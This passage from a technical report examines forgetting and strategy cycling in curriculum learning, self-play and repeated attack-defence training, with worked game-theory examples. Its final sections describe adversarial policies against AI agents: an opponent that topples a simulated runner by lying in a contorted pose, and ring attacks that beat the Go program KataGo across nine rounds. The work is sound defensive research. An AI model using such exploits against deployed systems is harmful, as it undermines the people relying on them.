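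A further test traced the decline to the network's predictions. On boards with eight boxes, the network trained on all 16 was worse than the one trained on eight at estimating the distance to a solution and at choosing the next push. These worse predictions left the search too unfocused to find some solutions.

The result fits this report's definition of forgetting fairly well. The network takes the whole board as input, so the right pushes on eight-box and 16-box boards don't conflict, and one policy could in principle handle both. But Feng and colleagues did not train a network on all sizes together, so the network may have been too small to handle them all. They also tested forgetting on only one puzzle.

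### Collapse and recovery in Minecraft

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found a more dramatic pattern in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021). Their agent played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. It had five minutes to obtain a requested item, which could be any of 107, from dirt to diamond tools. An item counted as discovered if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts.

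The teacher chose items by *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate. In one run where the teacher counted only improvements, the agent discovered as many as 79 items, but the total repeatedly dropped sharply and then recovered.

Kanitscheider and colleagues attribute the drops to a feedback loop. Suppose the agent gets slightly better at collecting saplings, which grow on the surface. The teacher requests saplings more often, so the agent spends more time on the surface and improves at collecting other surface items, which the teacher then requests too. The agent gets no practice underground and loses its mining skills. Only 24 of the 107 items are available on the surface, so the total falls sharply. After about 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the agent makes some progress underground again, the teacher requests underground items more often, and the total climbs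 back.

Kanitscheider and colleagues take the fast recovery as evidence that much of the skill was still present in the network. A forgetting score doesn't measure this remaining skill, so an agent that fails nearly 100% of the time may need far less training to regain the skill than it needed to learn it.

In a separate run, the teacher counted declines as well as improvements, and the collapses did not occur. The agent discovered 82 items, including every item it had discovered in the other runs. One policy could therefore hold both surface and underground skills, at least at the 5% level. This means the collapses were forgetting rather than cycling in the sense used here, although the paper calls them cycles.

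The peak totals, 79 and 82, are almost the same, so comparing only the best results would have hidden the instability. A clear weakness of the evidence is that the paper shows only one run of each kind, each taking 21 days on 32 graphics processors. It reports that results varied little between runs, but it also describes itself as partial work without the usual range of comparisons.

### The bidirectional rule

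The teacher that counted both improvements and declines worked as follows:

1. For each item, keep a running average of the agent's success rate that gives more weight to recent attempts. Call this p_fast.
2. Smooth p_fast in the same way to get a slower average, p_slow. When the agent improves, p_fast rises above p_slow. When it declines, p_fast falls below.
3. Pass both averages through a function f that magnifies changes at low success rates:

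   f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

4. Take the size of the difference, ignoring its sign:

   learning progress = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|

5. Compare each item's learning progress with the average across items, and convert the result to a sampling probability with an S-shaped curve. Items with unusually large changes get most of the practice, but the curve levels off so that one or two items can't take all of it.

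The one-directional teacher differed only in step 4, where it replaced negative differences with zero, so an item the agent was forgetting scored the same as one whose success rate hadn't changed.

Researchers call the unsigned difference *absolute learning progress*. Kanitscheider and colleagues credit the idea of choosing tasks by learning progress to earlier curricula, including those of Matiisen and colleagues (2017) and Portelas and colleagues (2019).

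The S-shaped curve never reaches zero, so every item keeps a small chance of selection. The teacher therefore still gets occasional results for old items, which deals with the stale scores described above. In the Minecraft run, these occasional checks were enough. Choosing all items equally often would also have kept old skills in practice, but a run that did so, with the same extra rewards for exploration, discovered only about 70 items.

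Learning progress also avoids a weakness of learnability, p(1 − p). The agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, a perfect agent has a success rate of 20%, and its learnability stays at 0.16. Its learning progress is zero because its success rate no longer changes.

However, the rule would need adjusting for anyone who wants reliable skills. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted as many items as possible above a 5% success rate, so they chose a function that gives little weight to changes at high success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as 0.19, while a fall from 95% to 75% counts as only 0.03. Success has to fall from 95% to about 30% before the decline counts as much as that rise. An engineer who cares about a robot's relapse from 95% to 75% should leave out step 3 or use a function that gives more weight to changes at high success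 rates.

The rule also responds only to changes in success rate. If the agent's success rate on an item has been zero for a long time, both averages are close to zero, and so is the item's learning progress. The Minecraft system therefore had a second safeguard. It gave the agent a bonus for collecting any item with a success rate below 10%, even if the teacher had requested a different one, which made forgotten items worth exploring for again.

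### Forgetting without a curriculum

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even on a single task, because the agent's own behaviour determines its training data. As a robot gets better at steering towards a door, it spends less time in awkward positions near the wall, so it gets less practice at recovering from them.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, measure this kind of forgetting without using old tasks. They train copies of the learner on outcomes drawn from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new to the learner, so its predictions should stay the same on average. Any change means the update has lost information, and the size of the change is the learner's *propensity to forget*.

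DQN is an algorithm that learns the value of each action. When it was trained on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, its measured propensity to forget rose while it was taking in new information and fell as its learning settled.

Forgetting also depended on the size of the replay buffer, the store of past play from which DQN draws its training data. Intermediate sizes worked best. With a small buffer, the agent trained only on its latest experience, and forgetting was high and unstable. With a very large one, it also trained on outdated experience, which led to moderate forgetting and slower learning.

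An engineer can't use these tests to decide how many levels to store in a curriculum, because the buffer held moments from one task, whereas buffers of levels hold whole environments for the agent to play again. The measure also detects inconsistent predictions, not failures on tasks that the agent used to solve, so it can't replace rerunning old failures. In an image-recognition test by Sanati and colleagues, the networks with the highest propensity to forget were among the most accurate, so a high value is not necessarily a fault.

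### From difficulty curricula to adversarial ones

The Sokoban and Minecraft results come from ordinary difficulty curricula, not from searches for tasks the agent currently fails. The Sokoban curriculum added boxes in a fixed order, and the Minecraft curriculum selected tasks on which the agent's performance was changing.

The gradient argument also applies to adversarial curricula, because it doesn't depend on why the training data changed, though the amount of forgetting could be larger or smaller. An adversarial teacher picks levels on which the agent does badly, and these may produce large gradients that move the weights further. But a forgotten skill is a weakness, so a teacher that searches widely should find it again and restore the practice. A teacher that searches only among variations of recent hard levels could take much longer to get back to a plain door. The one-directional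 Minecraft teacher didn't respond to falling success rates, so its collapses may be worse than those an adversarial teacher would cause.

Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*. They trained agents on simulated physics puzzles using Prioritized Level Replay, which stores levels and favours those with high estimated regret. The agent trained on small puzzles, then medium ones, then small ones again, and kept its stored levels throughout. Tests on separate medium puzzles showed that it lost much of its gain from the medium stage after returning to small puzzles. An agent with two changes to its learning method, including a cap on the size of its weights, kept more of the gain under the same curriculum.

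The experimenters changed the puzzle size themselves, so this experiment doesn't show that a regret-based teacher would cause such a loss on its own. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also say that they can't separate forgetting from other causes, such as the network becoming worse at learning. In a longer run on small puzzles alone, the unmodified agent's average reward declined after two billion steps while its weights kept growing. Performance can therefore fall even when the kind of level stays the same, so a drop on old levels doesn't prove that the curriculum caused it.

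## Why self-play returns to old strategies

An agent can return to an old strategy even if its network has forgotten nothing. In self-play, the agent trains to beat its latest opponent, and the best strategy for that may be one it gave up several opponents ago. Whether this happens depends mainly on how the strategies in the game fare against one another.

### Games with a consistent order

A game is *transitive* if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In such a game, if each new version of an agent beats the one before it, the newest version beats all the earlier ones. A 100-metre race is close to transitive, because a runner's time hardly depends on the opponents.

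Balduzzi and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the result of a match is the difference between two ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

φ(v, w) is positive if agent v beats agent w and negative if v loses. When the agents' ratings alone determine φ, the choice of training opponent makes no difference, because anything that raises v's rating improves its results against everyone.

With win rates, the choice does matter, because they can't go above 100%. Under Elo's formula, a small gain in rating changes the win rate P in proportion to P(1 − P). This product is 0.25 against an equal opponent but only about 0.01 against one the agent already beats 99% of the time, so the weaker opponent provides about 4% as much learning signal as the equal one. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves along with the agent.

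*Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki et al., 2021) proves a related result using the gradient dot products from the previous section. If the outcome of a match depends only on the difference in the players' ratings, the gradients from any two opponents have a dot product of zero or more. A small improvement against one opponent therefore never makes a player worse against another.

A game can be transitive without fitting Elo's formula. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo ratings fail to recover the order in some simple transitive games. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time. In the log-odds test described earlier, the sum around the loop is about 2.2 instead of zero, even though there is no cycle. A nonzero sum shows that Elo's model is wrong, but to establish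 a cycle, engineers also have to check that each agent in the loop beats the next.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the disc game

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock and always switches to the best response to its previous version will switch to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. It returns to its first strategy even though each new version wins every game against the one before it.

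The agent would return to rock even if it had a perfect record of every game it had played, because rock beats scissors. No single choice beats both rock and scissors, so under this report's definition the agent hasn't forgotten anything.

Real agents usually change in small steps. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the *disc game*, in which an agent is a point on a disc with coordinates v = (v₁, v₂). Its result against w = (w₁, w₂) is

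φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

If v and w are at distances r and s from the centre and at angles a and b, measured anticlockwise, this equals rs sin(b − a). An agent therefore beats every opponent less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to every opponent less than half a turn behind. Three points spaced evenly around a circle form a game of rock-paper-scissors, and the wins become more decisive as the points move outwards.

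The best response to a point on the rim is the rim point a quarter turn clockwise from it. On a disc of radius 1, the best response to (1, 0) is (0, −1), which wins by 1. Repeatedly taking the best response then leads to (−1, 0), (0, 1) and back to (1, 0). An agent that improves by small gradient steps against a copy of itself also moves clockwise around the centre.

Every agent scores zero on average against all opponents on the disc, because each win has a matching loss on the opposite side. Balduzzi and colleagues use this property to define a cyclic game. Only the agent at the centre never loses, because it draws with everyone.

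The gradient from training against an opponent w is (w₂, −w₁), so the gradients from two opponents w and u have the dot product w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. When the opponents are on opposite sides of the disc, the dot product is negative, and training against one makes the agent worse against the other. Forgetting can also involve a negative dot product, but in that case the weights could have moved somewhere that preserves both skills. In the disc game, no agent can beat both w and −w, because its score against −w is always minus its score against w.

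### Two players circling an equilibrium

The same circle appears in a simple game between two separate learners. One controls a number x and the other a number y. The first tries to lower, and the second to raise,

f(x, y) = xy

At the equilibrium, both numbers are zero. If x = 0, the product is zero whatever the second player does, and likewise if y = 0.

The robot and the moving obstacle play a version of this game. Recall that the robot goes left with probability p and the opponent blocks the left with probability q. Let x = p − ½ and y = q − ½, so that each number measures a preference for the left. The robot's chance of getting through becomes

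p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = ½ − 2xy

The robot therefore wants to lower xy and its opponent wants to raise it.

Suppose both sides learn by following their gradients continuously. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, and its slope with respect to y is x. The first player moves downhill and the second uphill, so

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x

The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes at the rate

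d(x² + y²)/dt = 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0

The distance stays constant, so the players circle the equilibrium forever. This is the left-right chase from the first section, in small steps.

The robot's success rate also oscillates. If the circle has a radius of 0.4, the rate swings between 34% and 66% twice per lap. Over a full lap, the average position is x = 0 and y = 0, which is the even mix that solves the game. Fictitious play, covered in a later section, takes advantage of this.

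Computers train in separate steps, and this makes the cycle worse. With step size η, the simultaneous update is

new x = x − ηy
new y = y + ηx

and the new squared distance is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The players spiral away from the solution even though every gradient is exact. With a step size of 0.1, their squared distance from the solution grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps, it is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 times as large, so the distance is about 1.64 times as large.

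Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't remove the cycle. At a step size of 0.1, one lap takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. At 0.05, a lap takes twice as many steps and increases the distance by 17%. If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first's new position, they keep circling at roughly the same distance.

### When learning has to return

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove a much more general result about a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. For each available action, a player adds up the payoff it would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixture of actions x that maximises

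total past payoff of x − h(x)

The penalty h, or *regulariser*, stops the player from putting all its probability on the action with the highest total. With one common choice of h, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its total. If paper has a slightly higher total than rock, the player chooses paper somewhat more often but still plays rock.

The theorem applies to two-player games in which one player wins what the other loses and each has a finite number of actions. The game must have an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions with positive probability, as in rock-paper-scissors. Both must learn in continuous time with a rule from this family, though each may use a different regulariser. Under these conditions, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often, from almost every starting point.

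The proof resembles the calculation for xy. It uses a quantity that stays constant during learning, as x² + y² did, to show that the players can't drift off indefinitely. It also shows that a set of starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, when each point is described by the differences between the actions' payoff totals. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system with these two properties almost always comes back close to its starting state.

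When a game has no equilibrium that uses every action, players can abandon some actions and still cycle among the others. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, the players would gradually give up that move and keep cycling among rock, paper and scissors. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always chooses the same action.

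Under these learning rules, a player's average payoff falls short of the best fixed strategy's by at most a constant divided by the training time, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee covers only the average, so a player's current strategy can keep cycling even when its long-run average payoff is nearly ideal. Engineers who deploy only the last checkpoint get the strategy from one point in the cycle, and they can't tell which point from the average.

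The theorem doesn't directly cover a neural network trained in separate steps on noisy data. It also sets no limit on how long a return takes, so in a game with many actions the first return could come long after any real training run has ended. It does show that cycles can occur even when the players use a good regulariser and learn from experience.

### Why cycles may narrow near the top

Self-play has worked well in Go and chess, so cycles can't be equally troublesome in every game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation that pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents overall skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles.

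The bottom holds the few strategies that lose to almost everything. In the middle, players have many styles, each with weaknesses that another can exploit. A chess opening, for example, may work well against some replies and badly against others. Players near the top have fewer such weaknesses, and their results depend more on skill than on style.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many games contain enormous cycles. Suppose each player can send n bits through its early moves while either side can still win. Then 2ⁿ strategies can each announce an identity, read the opponent's, and win or lose according to a table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. In Go, players can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own half of the board, so the game has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

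No sensible player would follow these strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to do so. The proof shows that the cycles exist, but not that training will encounter them.

The researchers therefore also measured the shape. For small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, they built about 1,000 players per game. They used standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and added some designed to lose. They then had all the players play one another and recorded the results in a large table.

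The researchers then divided the players into *Nash clusters*. They calculated the equilibrium of the table, put every player it used into the first cluster, and removed those players. They repeated this with the remaining players to form each further cluster until no players were left. All three strategies in pure rock-paper-scissors form one cluster, while each player in a transitive game without ties forms its own. Large clusters therefore indicate many competing styles at about the same level.

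In these games, the clusters were largest at medium skill and smaller towards the lowest and highest skill levels. The results from StarCraft II are harder to interpret because all 900 agents came from training a single system, AlphaStar. Each new agent trained to beat earlier ones, so the earliest looked unusually weak. Czarnecki and colleagues say that these results describe the games AlphaStar's agents played more than StarCraft itself.

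Colonel Blotto doesn't have this shape. Its clusters kept growing as skill increased, because a strong player must mix over more and more ways of dividing the coins. In games like this, engineers can't expect cycles to fade as the agents improve.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They sampled 120,000 games a month from the chess site Lichess, added games from another server, and treated each narrow band of ratings as one strategy. In every year they examined, the clusters were largest between ratings of about 1300 and 1700.

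This result may partly come from the method. Most players have ratings in the middle, so those bands have many real games, and between evenly matched bands a little noise can reverse which one appears stronger and create an apparent cycle. When there were no games between two bands with a particular one playing white, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can't contain a cycle. Sparse bands at the extremes could therefore look more orderly than they are. Czarnecki and colleagues also found that adding random noise to games with a perfect Elo order made the clusters considerably larger.

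Actual self-play in *Xiangqi*, or Chinese chess, provides some support. *JiangJun* (2023) reports that the game has a spinning-top shape and finds non-transitive results among agents from AlphaZero-style self-play. A system can still go through cycles while learning to play a serious board game well.

### How many opponents it takes

The width of the top affects how many opponents an agent needs. Suppose seven styles are equally strong overall, and each loses to at least one of the others. If an agent trains against only three of them, it may find a fourth style that beats all three but is no better overall. If it trains against all seven, any style that beats them all can't be one of the seven, so it must be stronger overall.

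Czarnecki and colleagues prove a version of this for Nash clusters. If the training population contains a whole cluster, any new agent that beats every member of the population must belong to a stronger cluster. They assume that training can find such an agent, which may be the main difficulty in practice.

They also tested a less strict rule on their tables of results. They started with a fixed number of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. They always picked the weakest player that qualified, to make progress as difficult as possible. Small populations got stuck in cycles in all the real games. Above a critical size, populations reached the strongest players in almost every experiment.

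In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling under this rule, while in a game with a perfect Elo order, a population of one was enough. When Sanjaya and colleagues applied the same procedure to their chess data, training converged with populations of 50 or more strategies. That threshold depends on how they divided the ratings, so it isn't a recommended number of opponents for a chess program.

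Nobody can work out the critical size from the rules of a large game, but an agent that starts higher on the spinning top may avoid the widest part. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that imitating human games and using built-in search both help agents start higher, so these systems should need fewer opponents. This fits the success of self-play in board games, although their comparison of existing systems assumes that the spinning-top account is correct.

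### Predators and prey

Cycles also appeared in robots that evolved against each other. *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) describes how predators and prey with only two strategies each can fall into the same four-step cycle as the robot and the obstacle. If each switch between strategies needs only a small genetic change, evolution can repeat the cycle more easily than it can discover a complex strategy.

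Nolfi and Floreano tested this in simulations of small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a simple camera, but the prey could drive twice as fast. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 movement updates; otherwise the prey won. Each species had 100 individuals, whose neural networks evolved for 100 generations.

The researchers then matched the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of every generation. Averaged over ten runs, performance didn't improve. In the best run, both sides improved for a while and then suddenly got worse. In all ten runs, the predators discovered and rediscovered two classes of strategy, one of which was to follow the prey and approach it.

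The populations in the experiment cycled even though each individual faced the best opponents from the previous ten generations. Keeping only recent opponents may not prevent cycling if the cycle is longer than the stored history or if the stored opponents all play in much the same way.

The result may also include some forgetting. The predator's network had only 30 connections and two thresholds, and the experiment didn't test whether one such network could beat both kinds of prey. If it could, the predators had lost a general skill they might have kept. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that simple, easily changed strategies can sometimes serve a population better than complex, general ones, because the opponents will soon change again. They also report that a richer environment made cycles less likely.

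Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, returned to predators and prey with a method designed to reject improvements that work only against the opponents used in training. Each species had 80 individuals. In each phase of 100 generations, ten individuals from one species evolved against ten opponents, while the other 70 opponents were left out of training. After each phase, the researchers tested the ten evolved individuals and the original 80 against all 80 opponents, and kept the 80 that performed best.

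A change that helped against the ten training opponents but hurt against the rest therefore tended to disappear. This is similar to testing a model on data it hasn't seen. If the robot in the building always went left, it might do well against ten opponents that block the right but would fail against others that block the left.

Simione and Nolfi also found that two features of the method sped up progress. The method grouped opponents by which individuals could beat them and trained against the strongest from each group. It also gave extra credit for good results against strong opponents.

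They describe their result as the first demonstration of long-term global progress in experiments of this kind. Their runs lasted up to 150,000 generations, much longer than the earlier ones. The robots' behaviour became more complex over time, although performance sometimes improved without added complexity. This is good evidence that cycles in a predator-prey contest aren't inevitable, but it comes from simulated robots in one type of contest. The filter also depends on the 70 other opponents being varied. If they all played the same way, it would accept the same short-sighted changes as before.

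### Learning rules that damp the cycle

Another solution is to change how the players learn, so that they spiral towards the equilibrium without a store of past opponents. One such rule is the *optimistic gradient*. Each player estimates where its opponent is going and responds to that position instead of the current one. The estimate assumes that the opponent will repeat its last move, so the opponent's next y is about

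y + (y − previous y) = 2y − previous y

In the game xy, the two updates become

new x = x − η(2y − previous y)
new y = y + η(2x − previous x)

Suppose the players start at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1. They have no earlier position to use, so their first step is an ordinary one to (1, 0.1), where the squared distance from the equilibrium is 1.01. The optimistic update then gives

new x = 1 − 0.1 × (2 × 0.1 − 0) = 0.98
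new y = 0.1 + 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.20

The squared distance falls to 1.0004. A second ordinary step would have led to (0.99, 0.20) and raised it to 1.0201.

Under the optimistic rule, the squared distance from the equilibrium soon shrinks by about 1% a step. After 100 steps, the players are about 0.61 from the equilibrium, compared with 1.64 under the ordinary rule. The optimistic rule converges in this game for any step size below about 0.58.

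This calculation assumes exact gradients. In reinforcement learning, each gradient is estimated from a limited number of noisy games. The optimistic update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which has five times the variance of a single gradient if the noise in successive gradients is independent. Abrupt changes in the opponent also make the update's prediction of the next gradient worse. The optimistic update is therefore most promising when both sides change smoothly and play many games per update.

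The second approach adds a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, a frozen policy that the agent uses only for comparison. In the game xy, let the reference position be (a, b). The first player now minimises

xy + ½τ(x − a)²

and the second maximises

xy − ½τ(y − b)²

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like friction. With small enough steps, the players spiral inwards and stop.

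However, they stop away from the equilibrium unless the reference is already there. With the reference at (1, 0) and τ = 0.5, they settle at (0.2, 0.4), about 0.45 from the equilibrium. The remedy is to make this position the new reference and train again. Each round multiplies the distance by about 0.45, so after five rounds it is below 0.02.

A stronger penalty damps the cycle faster in each round but keeps the players closer to the old reference, so they need more rounds. With τ = 2, each round multiplies the distance by about 0.89. At a step size of 0.1, a penalty with τ below about 0.05 is too weak to overcome the outward drift from the training steps.

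This is consistent with the recurrence theorem, in which regularised players keep cycling, because the two penalties work differently. In follow-the-regularised-leader, the penalty affects how a player turns its total past payoffs into a strategy but leaves the payoffs unchanged. With a reference policy, every step away from the reference lowers the player's payoff. This changes the game, so the quantity that used to stay constant now shrinks.

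DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 system for the board game Stratego, used this approach with neural networks. Stratego players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces, so a predictable player is easy to exploit. DeepNash used regularised Nash dynamics and replaced its reference policy in rounds, as described above. It learned by playing against its current self and didn't need a library of old opponents.

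## What happens to old attacks over repeated rounds of attack and defence

When an attacker and a defender take turns improving, each round of training could undo an earlier fix. Researchers have studied such rounds in simulated robots, the board game Go and language models. In Go, where the evidence is best, defenders continued to resist old attacks, but new variants kept working. The clearest case of forgetting was a simulated robot that trained only against the latest attack.

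### Retraining a simulated runner

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied a game between two simulated humanoid robots, in which a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both robots had trained for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of each other, and the blocker won 48% of their games.

The researchers froze the runner and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. The opponent won 87% of its games by lying on the ground in a contorted pose, which made the runner fall over without being touched. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. It could still run well, but seeing the unfamiliar pose disrupted its control.

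They then retrained one copy of the runner against the adversary alone. The adversary's win rate dropped to around 10%, but this runner "catastrophically forgets" how to play against the ordinary blocker. They retrained another copy against either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game. This copy defended about as well against the adversary, and the ordinary blocker won 57% of games against it. Its forgetting score against the ordinary blocker is therefore 57 − 48 = 9 percentage points.

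The mixed training serves as a joint-training test. It shows that one policy can hold most of both skills, so the runner that met only the adversary had mainly forgotten the ordinary game. The 9 points are harder to classify. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on information that helps against ordinary blockers but that an adversary can easily manipulate. If so, a runner that stops using this information must lose a little of its skill against ordinary blockers, and more practice wouldn't recover all of it.

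The retraining followed the same procedure as the adversary's training, so it took less than 3% as many steps as the runner's original training. A skill built over hundreds of millions of steps can be lost quickly once training no longer exercises it.

Gleave and colleagues also trained new adversaries against both retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original one had, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. They also beat the original runner, so retraining had not created this weakness. The experiment ended there, so it doesn't show whether a runner that learned to avoid tripping would again lose to the contorted pose.

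### The ring attack on KataGo

The runner was not a particularly strong player, so its weaknesses might have come from lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches, and more visits make it stronger.

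The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They added a rule against early passing, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the search against the patched program, they found a completely different attack.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human player. But the adversary loses to human amateurs, who can defend by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

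In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. Using a slightly different version of the ring attack, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

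In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the contest for another year. The developer had added more positions as players found new kinds of ring, until these positions made up a few tenths of a percent of training games. The table gives the win rate of each newly trained ring adversary against the network it targeted, with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

| KataGo network | New adversary's win rate |
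|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% |
| May 2023 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 75% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training and different starting points, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo was getting weaker. Each network did resist attacks that its developer had already put into training. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 3% against the May 2024 one. Another adversary, which beat the December network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones, won none of 200 games against the May network.

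The adversary from May 2024 used a larger ring and still won 56% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. It also beat older KataGo networks, so KataGo had not lost an earlier defence against large rings.

Besides rerunning old failures, as described earlier, engineers can try each new attack on old checkpoints. If an old checkpoint resists the attack, the agent may have lost a defence. If every old checkpoint fails too, the attack has probably exposed a weakness the agent has always had.

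Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which combines information from across the board differently from KataGo's convolutional network. A ring adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines both designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play, since an agent that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its misjudgement of rings.

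### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer used a small number of ring positions because he also wanted to preserve the program's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tried a much heavier defence. They started with the June 2022 network and the original ring adversary, which they labelled v₀ and a₀, and repeated two steps for nine rounds:

1. Train the defender vₙ from vₙ₋₁. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, aₙ₋₁, and the rest against itself.
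2. Freeze vₙ and train the adversary aₙ from aₙ₋₁ to beat it.

To choose the mixture, they ran a preliminary experiment on stored games, varying the share of self-play data from 25% to 99%. Shares of 80% or less often made the network much weaker against a frozen earlier version of itself. Shares of 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary. They settled on 90% self-play data, which corresponds to 82% of the games because the defender learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary.

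In every round, the defender quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversaries played very poor Go by normal standards. With at least 16 visits, the defenders also generally beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. The final defender, v₉, beat a₁ to a₈.

But a₉, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games against v₉ at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training a₉ took about 26% as much computation as training v₉. It also beat every earlier defender at 4,096 visits, so v₉ had not lost a defence that an earlier version had.

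Tseng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed without training against the defender in all nine rounds. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had discovered rings, and trained it directly against v₉. It found its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with about 5% of the computation that had gone into v₉. A person can defend against this attack too, by capturing one of the many stones the adversary leaves exposed.

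The defence still had some value. This adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original had won 97% against the undefended network at the same number of visits. Another new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Attacks that work at high visits had become harder to find, though a₉ shows that v₉ can still be beaten there.

The cross-play results don't look like cycling, since newer defenders beat older adversaries and newer adversaries beat older defenders. The size of the group inside the ring did change back and forth. It was very large for a₂, small for a₄ to a₆, and small again for a₉, which could look like a cycle to someone who only watched the games. But v₉ could beat a₄ to a₆ and not a₉, so the later attack differed in some way that affected the network's play.

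The defenders became slightly weaker at ordinary play. The original network beat v₉ in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, although v₉ still played far better than any human.

### Why the old attacks stayed fixed

KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent data. The defenders' window held 68 million examples at the start, enough to keep the games from every earlier round, so v₉ could still learn from games against a₀ to a₇ while it trained against a₈. Tseng and colleagues say this overlap "likely" contributed to the lasting defences, though it was not an intentional design choice.

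The window was barely large enough to keep the earliest games. The nine rounds of defence took 256 million training steps and, at roughly 250,000 new examples per million steps, added about 64 million examples. The window grows slowly as data accumulate, but a few more rounds would probably have pushed out the earliest games. The experiment may therefore have ended just before it could show what happens without them.

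Another plausible explanation is that practice against a₈ refreshed the defence against a₁, since all the adversaries used rings. This could be true even though the defences didn't carry over well to new rings, because maintaining an old skill may require less similarity between attacks than acquiring a new one.

The defenders also changed little in each round. Tseng and colleagues used a tenth of KataGo's default learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, because the default caused a large initial drop in strength. All nine rounds together added only about 2% to the network's training steps. The bound by Mirzadeh and colleagues suggests that a network forgets less when its weights move less. But brief retraining doesn't always prevent forgetting, since the runner lost its ordinary skill after a similarly small amount of it.

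The adversaries seem to be evidence against the window explanation. They trained for many more steps with a smaller window, so by the end of each round it held no games from the previous one. Yet the newer adversaries still beat earlier defenders, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attacks transfer well to older defenders.

This is weak evidence about memory, because an adversary can beat v₃ again without remembering how it did so before. A new ring attack is enough if v₃ never learned to resist it. The adversaries could have forgotten all their earlier methods and still produced the same results. The defender has a harder task, since it must resist the same old attack every time that attack returns.

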